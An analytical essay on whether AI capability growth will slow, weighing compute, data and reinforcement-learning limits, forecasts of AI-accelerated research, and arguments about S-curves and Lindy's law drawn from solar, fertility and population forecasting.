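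A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so outsiders can partly foresee a slowdown. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The current record holder, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the equivalent of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million by January 2028. If the trend continued, the record would be about 6 million by then, so either another site will be larger than Hyperion or the trend will have slowed. Developers can also spread a training run over several sites, so the size of the largest site limits them less.

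Long construction times also slow spending. Epoch AI argues that investors prefer to scale up in steps, perhaps tenfold each, and to see the return on one before paying for the next. Compute grows tenfold a year if each step takes one year, but only 3.2 times a year if each takes two. Steps used to be short because developers could rent the chips they needed, but developers now have to order chips and build sites for them.

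Data is the input whose limit is hardest to put a date on. A common rule for training a model efficiently is to increase the text in proportion to the square root of compute, so fivefold growth in compute calls for about 2.2 times as much text. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that developers would use up the stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032. Developers can also train models on text that models generate, or on problems whose answers a computer can check, neither of which uses up that stock. Nobody has shown how much these substitutes can replace human text outside mathematics and programming.

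### What slower compute growth would do

Suppose time horizons grow eightfold a year, or one doubling every four months, while compute grows fivefold. If all progress scales with compute, the horizon is proportional to compute raised to the power c, where

c = ln 8 / ln 5 ≈ 1.29

Now suppose growth in compute slows to 1.5 times a year. This is roughly what better chips would provide if companies stopped raising their budgets, although the stock of chips would grow faster for the first few years. The horizon would then grow by a factor of 1.5^1.29, or 1.69, a year, and its doubling time would rise from 4 months to about 16. Going from a horizon of 16 hours to a working month of 167 hours would take four and a half years instead of 14 months.

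The result depends heavily on the assumption that all progress scales with compute. If half of the horizon's growth rate came from ideas that need no extra compute, the same slowdown would lengthen the doubling time to only 6.4 months.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, give a reason to think that ideas do need compute. Researchers find better training methods by running experiments, and experiments use chips. In their model, the horizon depends on training compute C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A, and efficiency improves according to

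dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ

E is the compute used for experiments, λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. A eventually grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Halving the growth rate of all compute therefore halves the growth rates of A and C, so the horizon's growth rate halves too.

To test part of this, Whitfill and colleagues compared models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose developers trained models of several sizes with the same methods. The logarithm of the horizon rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute over about four orders of magnitude, and doubling the compute lengthened the horizon by about 37%. The line flattened somewhat at the top, partly because the largest Llama models were trained on too little text for their size. The researchers inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks,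 and they call the evidence limited.

They then applied OpenAI's projection of its spending, which the press reported in September 2025. In it, compute grows at the old rate until about 2028 and then slows. A one-month horizon at 50% success then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and one at 80% success arrives seven years later than the simple trend implies. Longer and more reliable horizons are delayed more because more of the growth they need comes after the slowdown. If returns to compute also diminish, as the flattening might suggest, the delay for a one-week horizon grows from two years to seven.

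Accounting for human researchers changes the result little. If they contribute to new ideas and their number keeps growing, halving the growth of compute cuts the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. But the model assumes that AI researchers cannot replace experiments with thought, so it cannot be evidence against an acceleration of that kind.

The forecast's dates already look too late, because horizons have grown faster than the seven-month trend it started from. In OpenAI's data for 2018–2025, horizons and compute grew at nearly the same rate. In the example above, horizons grow noticeably faster than compute, so something other than total compute must explain the difference. The leading candidate is a new use of compute.

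### Ceilings within a training method

Reinforcement learning has had the clearest S-curves of any training method. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of chip time to study how performance rises with the compute spent on it. Most of their runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They kept 1,000 problems out of training and, every 100 training steps, had the model try each of these 16 times. They then fitted the average pass rate R to

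R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

C is the compute used so far, R0 the starting pass rate, A the limit, Cmid the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B the steepness. The pass rate follows a logistic curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute, and also when plotted against calendar time if compute grows exponentially.

Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of their largest run on this model, and the results up to 100,000 chip-hours stayed close to the extrapolation. The fitted limit for their best recipe was 0.61, with a margin of error of about 0.02 estimated from three repeated runs.

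The limit depended on the training setup. Calculating the model's last layer with greater numerical precision raised the limit from 0.52 to 0.61 in one comparison. Using larger batches of problems and allowing longer reasoning also raised it, although both slowed progress at first. A larger model had a much higher limit and overtook the smaller model using a sixth of the smaller model's reinforcement learning compute. Other changes, such as scaling the rewards differently, mostly affected how quickly the model approached the limit.

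If the curve has a steepness of 2, about what the best recipe had in one set of runs, a model goes from 10% to 90% of its total gain as compute rises ninefold. OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3, so one generation of models could cover most of the curve. A developer that kept the same model, problems and recipe would soon gain very little from more compute.

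A pass-rate limit of 0.61 means that a particular model, trained in a particular way, should never solve more than about 61% of a set of problems on average. Developers change both the model and the training, so the next model may solve most of the rest and still have room to improve on longer work. The same model would also have a lower limit on harder problems and a higher one on easier ones, so we can't infer much about capability in general from such a limit.

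The limit is also extrapolated in most runs. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares Khatri's curve with a simpler law in which each doubling of compute adds the same amount to performance. Both fit the training data almost perfectly, with an average R² above 0.99, because the plateau usually appears only at amounts of compute beyond most researchers' budgets. S-curves fitted against time have the same identifiability problem. The two laws' forecasts held up well to twice the compute in mathematics but varied more in coding and planning.

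### A one-off gain from reinforcement learning

*METR Time Horizons* predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, when developers can no longer expand reinforcement learning faster than their total budgets. Horizons would then return to doubling every seven months. By that point, two years of doubling every three and a half months would have made them about ten times as long as they would have been at the slower pace. Models would keep this gain, so the trend line would run parallel to the old one at a higher level, with no plateau.

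The date of the slowdown depends on figures that developers rarely publish. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for the training before it. If a developer started from that share in early 2025 and increased reinforcement learning compute tenfold a year and total compute fivefold a year, the share would double each year and reach half in late 2028. If it increased reinforcement learning compute tenfold every six months instead, the share would reach half by the end of 2025. By this argument, the slowdown could therefore have been due already or could still be two years away.

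The evidence for a slowdown so far comes from METR's 80% horizons. A commenter on the post saw little progress in these after GPT-4, a fast rise as reinforcement learning expanded, and a return to the earlier slope after o3 in 2025. Another commenter quoted METR staff who suspected that measurement noise had inflated some recent 50% horizons. METR's later doubling time of 3.6 months and the steady rise of the ECI are evidence against a return to the old pace by late 2026. A return in 2027 is still possible, though reinforcement learning on new kinds of work could delay it further.

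### AI that speeds up AI research

In 2025 Kwa and colleagues expected AI to automate a substantial part of AI research once time horizons reached tens of hours. The best models are now near that point, and METR thinks AI is responsible for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. Automating research could offset slower growth in compute. It could also produce superexponential growth for a time, if each improvement in AI speeds up research more than the loss of easy ideas slows it down.

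Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, express this condition in elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that a 1% change in another produces. Better algorithms affect the discovery of further ones directly, because past discoveries can make new ones easier or harder, and indirectly, because they make AI a better researcher. With the number of people and chips fixed, progress accelerates if

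direct effect + (effect of algorithms on AI capability × effect of capability on research) > 1

Growth is exponential if the direct effect and the loop through AI sum to 1, and it slows if they sum to less. The direct effect has been well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors, so growth will slow unless the loop through AI makes up the difference.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop would sustain itself if each extra point on the ECI raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since coding agents appeared. When the index rises 14 points a year, a gain of 9% per point multiplies research productivity by 3.3 a year, and a gain of 15% multiplies it by 7. They find that the gain per point has been rising recently, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

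In an essay for the blog Noahpinion, also in September 2026, Naam put the loop much further from this threshold, estimating that it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. OpenAI's agents finished only 86% of research tasks of under 15 minutes without human help, and Anthropic reported no research tasks that its AI completed with full autonomy. Naam expects AI to become superhuman where a computer can check the answers, and eventually to improve itself autonomously. He doubts that this self-improvement will run away without a conceptual breakthrough, though he adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

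The difference between 1.7 times too weak and 5 to 10 times too weak shows how poor the data are. Cunningham and colleagues rely on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, which may be overestimates. Naam emphasises reliable work without supervision, but AI can speed up research long before it can do that.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli of the research institute GovAI, separates two kinds of progress that a single measure of AI ability combines: capability, which lets AI do more research tasks, and efficiency, which lets each chip produce more research on the tasks AI can already do. Both are needed, because many copies of a weak researcher cannot replace a brilliant one, and a brilliant one is of limited use if the company can run only a few copies. In Tadepalli's simulations, research accelerates without limit in 49% of cases. Efficiency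 progress is the weaker of the two in 80% of cases, and published estimates of it differ by a factor of ten. The model leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, so 49% may be too high.

Even a loop that passes the threshold might do so only briefly. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", because AI will help with some parts of model development more than others. Suppose two steps of training each account for half of its cost, and AI makes one of them almost free. Total efficiency roughly doubles, then stalls until AI can improve the other step too. A chart of the spurt would be an S-curve, although the field might still be far from any ceiling. Shortages of chips, data or human judgement could end a spurt in the same way. Narayanan thinks human judgement will remain the bottleneck, since people will keep the work that is too hard to specify as a task.

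The most aggressive forecast came on 10 November 2026, after METR's report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development. They define this roughly as a system so useful that a company would rather give up all its human researchers than do without AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given even odds of this happening before 2029.

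The estimated date depends on the method. Extending the recent pace in a straight line gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on automation gives late 2027, and extending workers' reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. The full model gives a median of February 2027, counting only the simulations that match the 1.7 figure.

That last result deserves the least weight. Before METR's report, the most aggressive version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November. Keeping only the simulations that match METR's estimate selects the model's most extreme futures, which is sensible only if both the estimate and the rest of the model are right. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that their model was wrong and have not settled why. Several of their other methods also rely on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's figures about itself,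 so the agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it seems.

Lifland and colleagues put the acceleration five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, while Naam places OpenAI's agents far behind it. Both can be right, because one comparison concerns the speed of research and the other how long agents can work reliably on their own. An acceleration of 1.7 is also consistent with Naam's view of the loop. If AI makes research 1.7 times as fast and its contribution then stops growing, progress follows a steeper exponential. In the example of slower compute growth, this would shorten the doubling time from 16 months to about 9, still more than twice the original 4. The forecasts for 2027 require AI's contribution to stay at its new level or keep growing. Naam and Cunningham and colleagues made their estimates before METR had published evidence of how large that contribution was.

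### Deliberate slowdowns

Laboratories or governments could also slow the growth of AI capability deliberately. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher safe. OpenAI has said, in a statement Narayanan quotes with approval, that the industry should not pursue fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely". Cunningham and colleagues note that politics and regulation could slow deployment even if the technical conditions for acceleration are met.

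A slowdown's effect on the trend would depend on what it restricted. If a company kept training models but delayed their release, the public trend would flatten and then jump. If everyone stopped training for six months and then resumed at a doubling every four months, horizons would grow at the same rate as before but stay about 2.8 times shorter than on the old trend. A lasting limit on training compute would slow growth for as long as it applied, although better methods could still raise capability. Narayanan would rather regulate the closed loop in which AI develops AI without people, which could prevent superexponential growth while leaving ordinary exponential growth in place.

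A curve fitted during any of these slowdowns could show an inflection point and a ceiling, but the ceiling would last only as long as the policy. A deliberate slowdown would also leave the 2027 forecasts untested, since Lifland and colleagues assumed there wouldn't be one.

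## The argument that every exponential becomes an S-curve

Many people who expect AI to level off don't point to a shortage of chips, money or data. They rely on a general rule, that all exponentials eventually become S-curves. Written out in full, their argument has four steps:

1. Nothing physical can grow without limit.
2. AI capability depends on physical inputs, such as chips and electricity.
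3. Growth in AI capability will therefore end.
4. It will therefore end before AI reaches some level that people fear or hope for.

### Why a limit need not be a low one

Almost nobody disputes the claims about physical limits and physical inputs. Together they make it very likely that a machine's abilities can't grow forever, although a measure of those abilities might. For example, METR's time horizon would become infinite if an AI's success rate stopped falling as tasks got longer, which wouldn't require infinitely many chips.

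The claim that every exponential becomes an S-curve doesn't show that growth will end below a particular level, because it doesn't establish where the ceiling is. Intel's 4004 processor had about 2,300 transistors in 1971. Someone could have used the same argument that year to conclude that no chip would ever have a million. The premises would have been true, but later chips passed a million transistors.

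A sceptic who wants to put a probability on the conclusion has to say how likely various ceilings are. Suppose someone thinks the ceiling on the time horizon is equally likely to fall in each tenfold interval between 16 hours and 16 million hours. There are six such intervals, and a working month of 167 hours is near the top of the first, so the chance that AI never reaches a one-month horizon is about one in six. If the ceiling could be at most 1,600 hours, the chance would be one in two. The answer depends on the range, and knowing that a ceiling exists doesn't help anyone choose the range.

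### Other ways for growth to end

Growth with a limit does not have to follow an S-curve. It can stop abruptly, as the airspeed record did. It can also overshoot that limit. In 1944 the US Coast Guard released 29 reindeer on St Matthew Island in the Bering Sea. The herd grew to about 6,000 by 1963, stripped the island of the lichen it ate in winter, and collapsed to 42 by 1966.

Growth can also slow and then resume. American oil production rose again after almost forty years of decline. *Population projections*, an article on the UN's forecasts, describes a milder case. World population grew by fewer people each year through the 1990s, which encouraged the belief that a peak was near, but the yearly increase began to rise again from 2000.

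For AI, a war that cut off the supply of advanced chips could cause an abrupt stop. Companies could also overshoot, borrowing for data centres that their revenue can't support, and then cut training budgets. Existing models would keep working, so capability wouldn't collapse like the reindeer herd, but progress could stall for years. Neither event would necessarily show up in the data beforehand. A logistic curve gives some warning, so METR's finding of no slowdown is evidence against a nearby logistic ceiling, but it is little evidence against a sudden stop.

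### The slogan as a warning

A more careful sceptic can use the slogan just as a warning against extending a trend without a model of its causes, which is hard to fault. Exponential growth lasts as long as its causes do, and a straight line on a logarithmic chart doesn't show what they are. Someone who expects the time horizon to double every four months for another five years is forecasting 15 doublings, or growth by a factor of about 33,000. They should be able to say what would have to keep growing and who would pay for it, though a forecast of two more doublings needs much less support.

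The warning justifies wide margins of error on distant forecasts. It isn't a reason to expect growth below the trend line, because unknown causes can also speed a trend up, as happened to METR's time horizons after 2023. The warning also applies to sceptics who fit an S-curve to the same data without a model of the causes. They are extrapolating too, and they have added a ceiling that the data can't identify.

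### Alexander's counterexamples

In a May 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay, Scott Alexander accepts that exponentials end but argues that they needn't end when someone happens to be analysing them. He gives three cases in which forecasters expected a trend to bend too early: the United Nations' fertility projections, the International Energy Agency's solar scenarios, and Ge and colleagues' S-curve for METR's data, which new models overtook almost at once.

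The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have over her life at current birth rates. Do the Math's *whiff after whiff* (2024) compares successive UN projections with what happened. South Korea's rate fell from 1.22 in 2010 to 0.91 in 2019, and Finland's from 1.86 to 1.36, while the UN kept projecting a recovery in both. Bhutan's rate dropped well below the level earlier projections gave for 2040.

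Alexander says the UN expected these declines to continue more slowly. But the Australian magazine Inside Story reports that the UN assumed fertility would rise for the rest of the century in the United States, China, Russia, Japan and Germany, all of which have low fertility. The UN's error in these countries was therefore larger than Alexander suggests, and of a different kind, because it was forecasting a rebound. A falling birth rate also isn't exponential growth.

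The solar case is closer to AI because solar was growing fast. Auke Hoekstra, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, plotted the growth projected in each year's edition of the agency's *World Energy Outlook* against actual installations. (Alexander's essay calls the source the "World Energy Organization".) In 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why Does the IEA Always Underestimate Solar Energy’s Rapid Growth* (2017), Hoekstra says that every *Outlook* since 2002 had assumed solar would hardly grow or would even contract. The 2018 edition projected that annual installations would decline until 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018).

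Other comparisons support the chart. *Why solar keeps being underestimated* (Creutzig, 2017) compares the average growth in total capacity between 1998 and 2010, 38% a year, with agency projections of 16% to 32%. Over ten years, growth of 19% a year multiplies capacity by almost six, and growth of 38% multiplies it by 25. Even Greenpeace's scenarios were too low. Carbon Brief's *Exceptional new normal* reports that the agency later acknowledged that some of its expectations had been too pessimistic.

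In the agency's defense, the lines on Hoekstra's chart are scenarios, not predictions, and the main one assumed that governments would keep roughly their existing policies. Koomey argues in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* that installations had been growing rapidly under those policies, so there was no reason for growth to stop as soon as each scenario began. The scenarios also conflicted with what engineers knew about costs, which had fallen 20–25% with each doubling of cumulative production. The world had about 500 gigawatts of solar power at the end of 2018. Adding a constant 100 gigawatts a year for two decades would multiply the total by five and, at that rate, cut costs by 40% to 49%. Such a large drop in price would probably increase annual installations rather than leave them constant.

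If annual solar installations stayed constant, total capacity would rise in a straight line, not an S-curve, reaching 1,200 gigawatts by the end of 2025. The actual total was close to 3,000. The agency wrongly predicted a slowdown, but it didn't predict a limit on total capacity.

### Were the cases selected?

Alexander calls his list a "Hall of Fame" of misidentified sigmoids, so he chose the cases because the forecasts failed. The cases show that experts can expect a bend too early for many years in a row, but not how often forecasts of a bend fail, because he doesn't count the ones that succeeded. The list also contains fewer independent failures than it appears to, because an agency that uses a similar assumption in more than a dozen reports is closer to repeating one mistake than to making a dozen separate ones.

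For its fertility comparison, Do the Math picked six countries because their fertility had fallen the most, which favours cases where fertility fell more than expected. The blog found the same pattern in India, China and the United States, which it included for their size. But a commenter who had studied the countries where most future births will occur reported that fertility in most of them had fallen less than the UN expected. *Population projections* similarly notes that after 2002 each new UN projection of world population was higher than the last.

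Forecasters anticipated the bend in the world population curve. Population was growing about 2% a year in the late 1960s, and at that rate it would have reached about 9.8 billion in 2020, but it reached only 7.8 billion. Our World in Data's *The UN has made population projections for more than 50 years* (2023) finds that most UN projections since 1968 were within 1% or 2% of the outcome and none was off by more than 5%. The National Academies' *Beyond Six Billion* (2000) found that the past projections it examined for the year 2000 were all too high, as growth slowed a little more than demographers had predicted.

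Population forecasters had advantages that AI forecasters lack. Most people alive today will still be alive in thirty years, so much of the future population is already known, and errors for individual countries partly cancel out in the world total. Hubbert also predicted the timing of the 1970 peak in American oil output fairly well, using estimates of how much oil was in the ground.

Growth in solar power has since slowed, and Alexander's claim that the amount deployed grows at the same rate every year was already out of date when he made it. Annual installations grew by 85% in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 12% in 2025, according to figures from the trade association SolarPower Europe in RenewEconomy's *The solar age is firmly established*. In December 2025 the research firm BloombergNEF forecast a small decline for 2026, to 649 gigawatts. Ten months later it expected 584 gigawatts, a fall of 10.8%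 from 2025, according to pv magazine's *BloombergNEF forecasts 584 GW of solar installations in 2026* (2026).

BloombergNEF had predicted the fall in solar additions and its main cause, a slowdown in China, though in early 2025 it still expected 753 gigawatts for 2026. The fall may be temporary. The consultancy GlobalData attributes it to policy changes in China, the United States and Pakistan and expects a recovery from 2027, according to Power Technology's *Global solar PV additions to fall in 2026 for first time* (2026). SolarPower Europe projects 864 gigawatts in 2030, which would be a record.

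A fair test would collect forecasts before anyone knew the results. The closest thing to one is Sood and colleagues' comparison across 25 technologies, in which assuming no improvement for five years gave better predictions than every smooth curve, including the exponential. That result is evidence against any general rule that trends last longer than skeptical forecasters expect. In the cases above, forecasters did best when they knew something specific about the cause, such as the ages of people already alive or a change in Chinese electricity pricing.

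### Lindy's law

Alexander also thinks the best way to predict when a trend will end is to understand its cause. For people who consider AI too mysterious to model, he recommends Lindy's law. In his version, a trend of unknown cause should continue for about as long as it has already lasted. He dates the present era of AI progress from 2019, which makes it seven years old, so by this rule it should continue for about seven more.

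To get probabilities, he assumes that the lengths of trends follow a Pareto distribution, in which very long durations are rare but not negligible. If a trend is T years old, its chance of lasting at least t more years is

(T / (T + t))^α

where α, the exponent, controls how quickly the chance falls. Alexander uses an exponent of 1. The chance that the trend ends within two years is then 1 − T/(T + 2), or 2/(T + 2). For a seven-year-old trend this is 2/9, or 22%.

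The median remaining life equals the trend's age, because the formula gives one half when t equals T. The mean is infinite, because total lifespans between 7 and 14 years add 4.9 years to it, lifespans between 14 and 28 years add another 4.9, and so does every further doubling. Alexander says the law describes what happens "on average", but his figure of seven more years is the median, not the mean.

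*The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) shows that the mean and median remaining lifetime can't both equal the age. The mean equals the age only if the exponent is 2. For a seven-year-old trend, the median then falls to 2.9 years and the chance of ending within two years rises to 40%. Both versions are called Lindy's law, and nothing about AI favours one exponent over the other.

Ord also explains why the law can work for things that aren't becoming more durable. Suppose a trend has the same chance of ending every year, but nobody knows what that chance is. If the trend has lasted seven years, a high yearly chance becomes less likely, so an observer should expect it to have more years left than they did at the start.

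The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott gave another justification in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). If you come across something at a random moment in its existence, there is an even chance that you are in the first half. Gott had used this reasoning at the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, to give it an even chance of standing for between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it came down 20 years later.

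### When age is a poor guide

Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, argues that Gott's reasoning holds for something whose age you don't know. Once you learn the age, the forecast depends on what you already believed about how long such things last. For example, a 60-year-old doesn't have an even chance of reaching 120. Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department and offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each of the six oldest, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour, that it would not live to twice its current age. Gott declined, and all six dogs died before reaching that age.

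Gott's rule gives a 95% range for how much longer something will last, from one thirty-ninth of its present age to 39 times that age. Of 313 world leaders in power on the day his paper appeared, about 94% left office within the range, but the range is so wide that for a seven-year-old trend it runs from two months to 273 years. Ord adds that if someone observes a thing at a random moment in its life, a guess that its remaining life equals its present age is as likely to be too high as too low. This holds for any kind of thing, even human lives, where nearly every individual guess is bad.

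Caves accepts the rule only for a phenomenon with no identifiable time scale, and AI progress has several. For example, if capital spending on AI kept growing 70% a year, it would reach about 40% of the world's present output in seven years. Progress could continue with less money, through better methods or cheaper chips, but someone who knows these figures should give the spending trend less than an even chance of lasting until 2033.

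Alexander has a good answer to this. He offers the law only to people who decline to use such knowledge, and describes the seven-year figure as what follows from "ignoring everything we know". Anyone who objects that data centres cost too much has begun to model AI progress, and can compare their model with the published ones.

The choice of start date is harder to defend. The table uses three plausible dates, with 2026 as the present.

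| Start of the trend | Age | Chance of ending within two years (exponent 1) | Same chance with exponent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, when the AlexNet program made neural networks dominant in image recognition | 14 years | 12.5% | 23% |
| 2019, the start of METR's series | 7 years | 22% | 40% |
| 2024, the first reasoning models | 2 years | 50% | 75% |

Alexander's essay gives some support to the row for 2024. He says the median wait until a trend changes shape should equal the time since its last change, and the doubling times of METR's horizons shortened in about 2024. By that rule, there is an even chance of another change within two years. That change could be a further acceleration, so the chance of a slowdown is below 50%. A defender of the law could also average over the three dates, which gives 28% with an exponent of 1.

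Whether Lindy's law applies to AI progress also depends on which group of things AI progress belongs to. The law fits books, since those that have been in print for centuries tend to stay in print, but it doesn't fit dogs, which have less time left as they get older. Ord finds that the effect disappears when the yearly risk of ending rises exponentially with age, as it does for adult humans.

Claiming ignorance doesn't settle the choice, because people who claim it can still assign different probabilities. The sceptic also claimed to know very little, but gave the ceiling an equal chance of falling within each of the next six factors of ten. If horizons grow tenfold a year, roughly METR's latest pace, they will reach that ceiling within six years. The chance of reaching it is one in six in the first year, one in five in the second if growth continues through the first, and higher in each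 later year. The chance that growth ends within two years is 33%, not far from Lindy's 22%, but each year of continued growth makes an early end more likely, whereas under Lindy's law it becomes less likely.

The law is still modestly useful despite these objections. Someone who is certain that a long-running trend will end this year but can give no reason is probably overconfident. The 22% figure, however, is too sensitive to the start date and exponent to be relied on heavily.

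### Who bears the burden of proof

Alexander is right that it is a strong claim to say AI will never reach some alarming level. He argues that people who make this claim should either present a model of AI progress and say where the existing models go wrong, or explain why they reject Lindy's law.

The same demand applies to someone who says that AI will reach the level by 2028, since they are claiming that the causes of growth will last until then. People who say only that they don't know are making neither claim, so they don't have to defend either. The record of past technologies gives some initial credibility to extrapolating a trend a few years ahead, but no further, and less far if the trend needs its inputs to multiply.

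Governments can make decisions about safety before either side has proved its case. A government that sees a 50% chance of a slowdown within two years also sees a 50% chance that growth continues. Whether it should prepare for continued growth depends on what preparation would cost and how much harm it would prevent. An investor about to lend money for a data centre may reasonably want stronger evidence of continued growth than a regulator deciding whether to require safety tests.

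A sceptic can meet Alexander's demand by naming a limit and working out when it would take effect. Money is the obvious candidate, but a limit on funding may take effect too late to support some sceptical claims. At recent growth rates, the time horizon would reach a working month about three years before AI spending reached a tenth of world output. Someone who thinks AI will never complete month-long software tasks therefore needs a limit that takes effect much sooner, such as a shortage of problems whose answers a computer can check. They also need a reason to think developers won't find a way around it.
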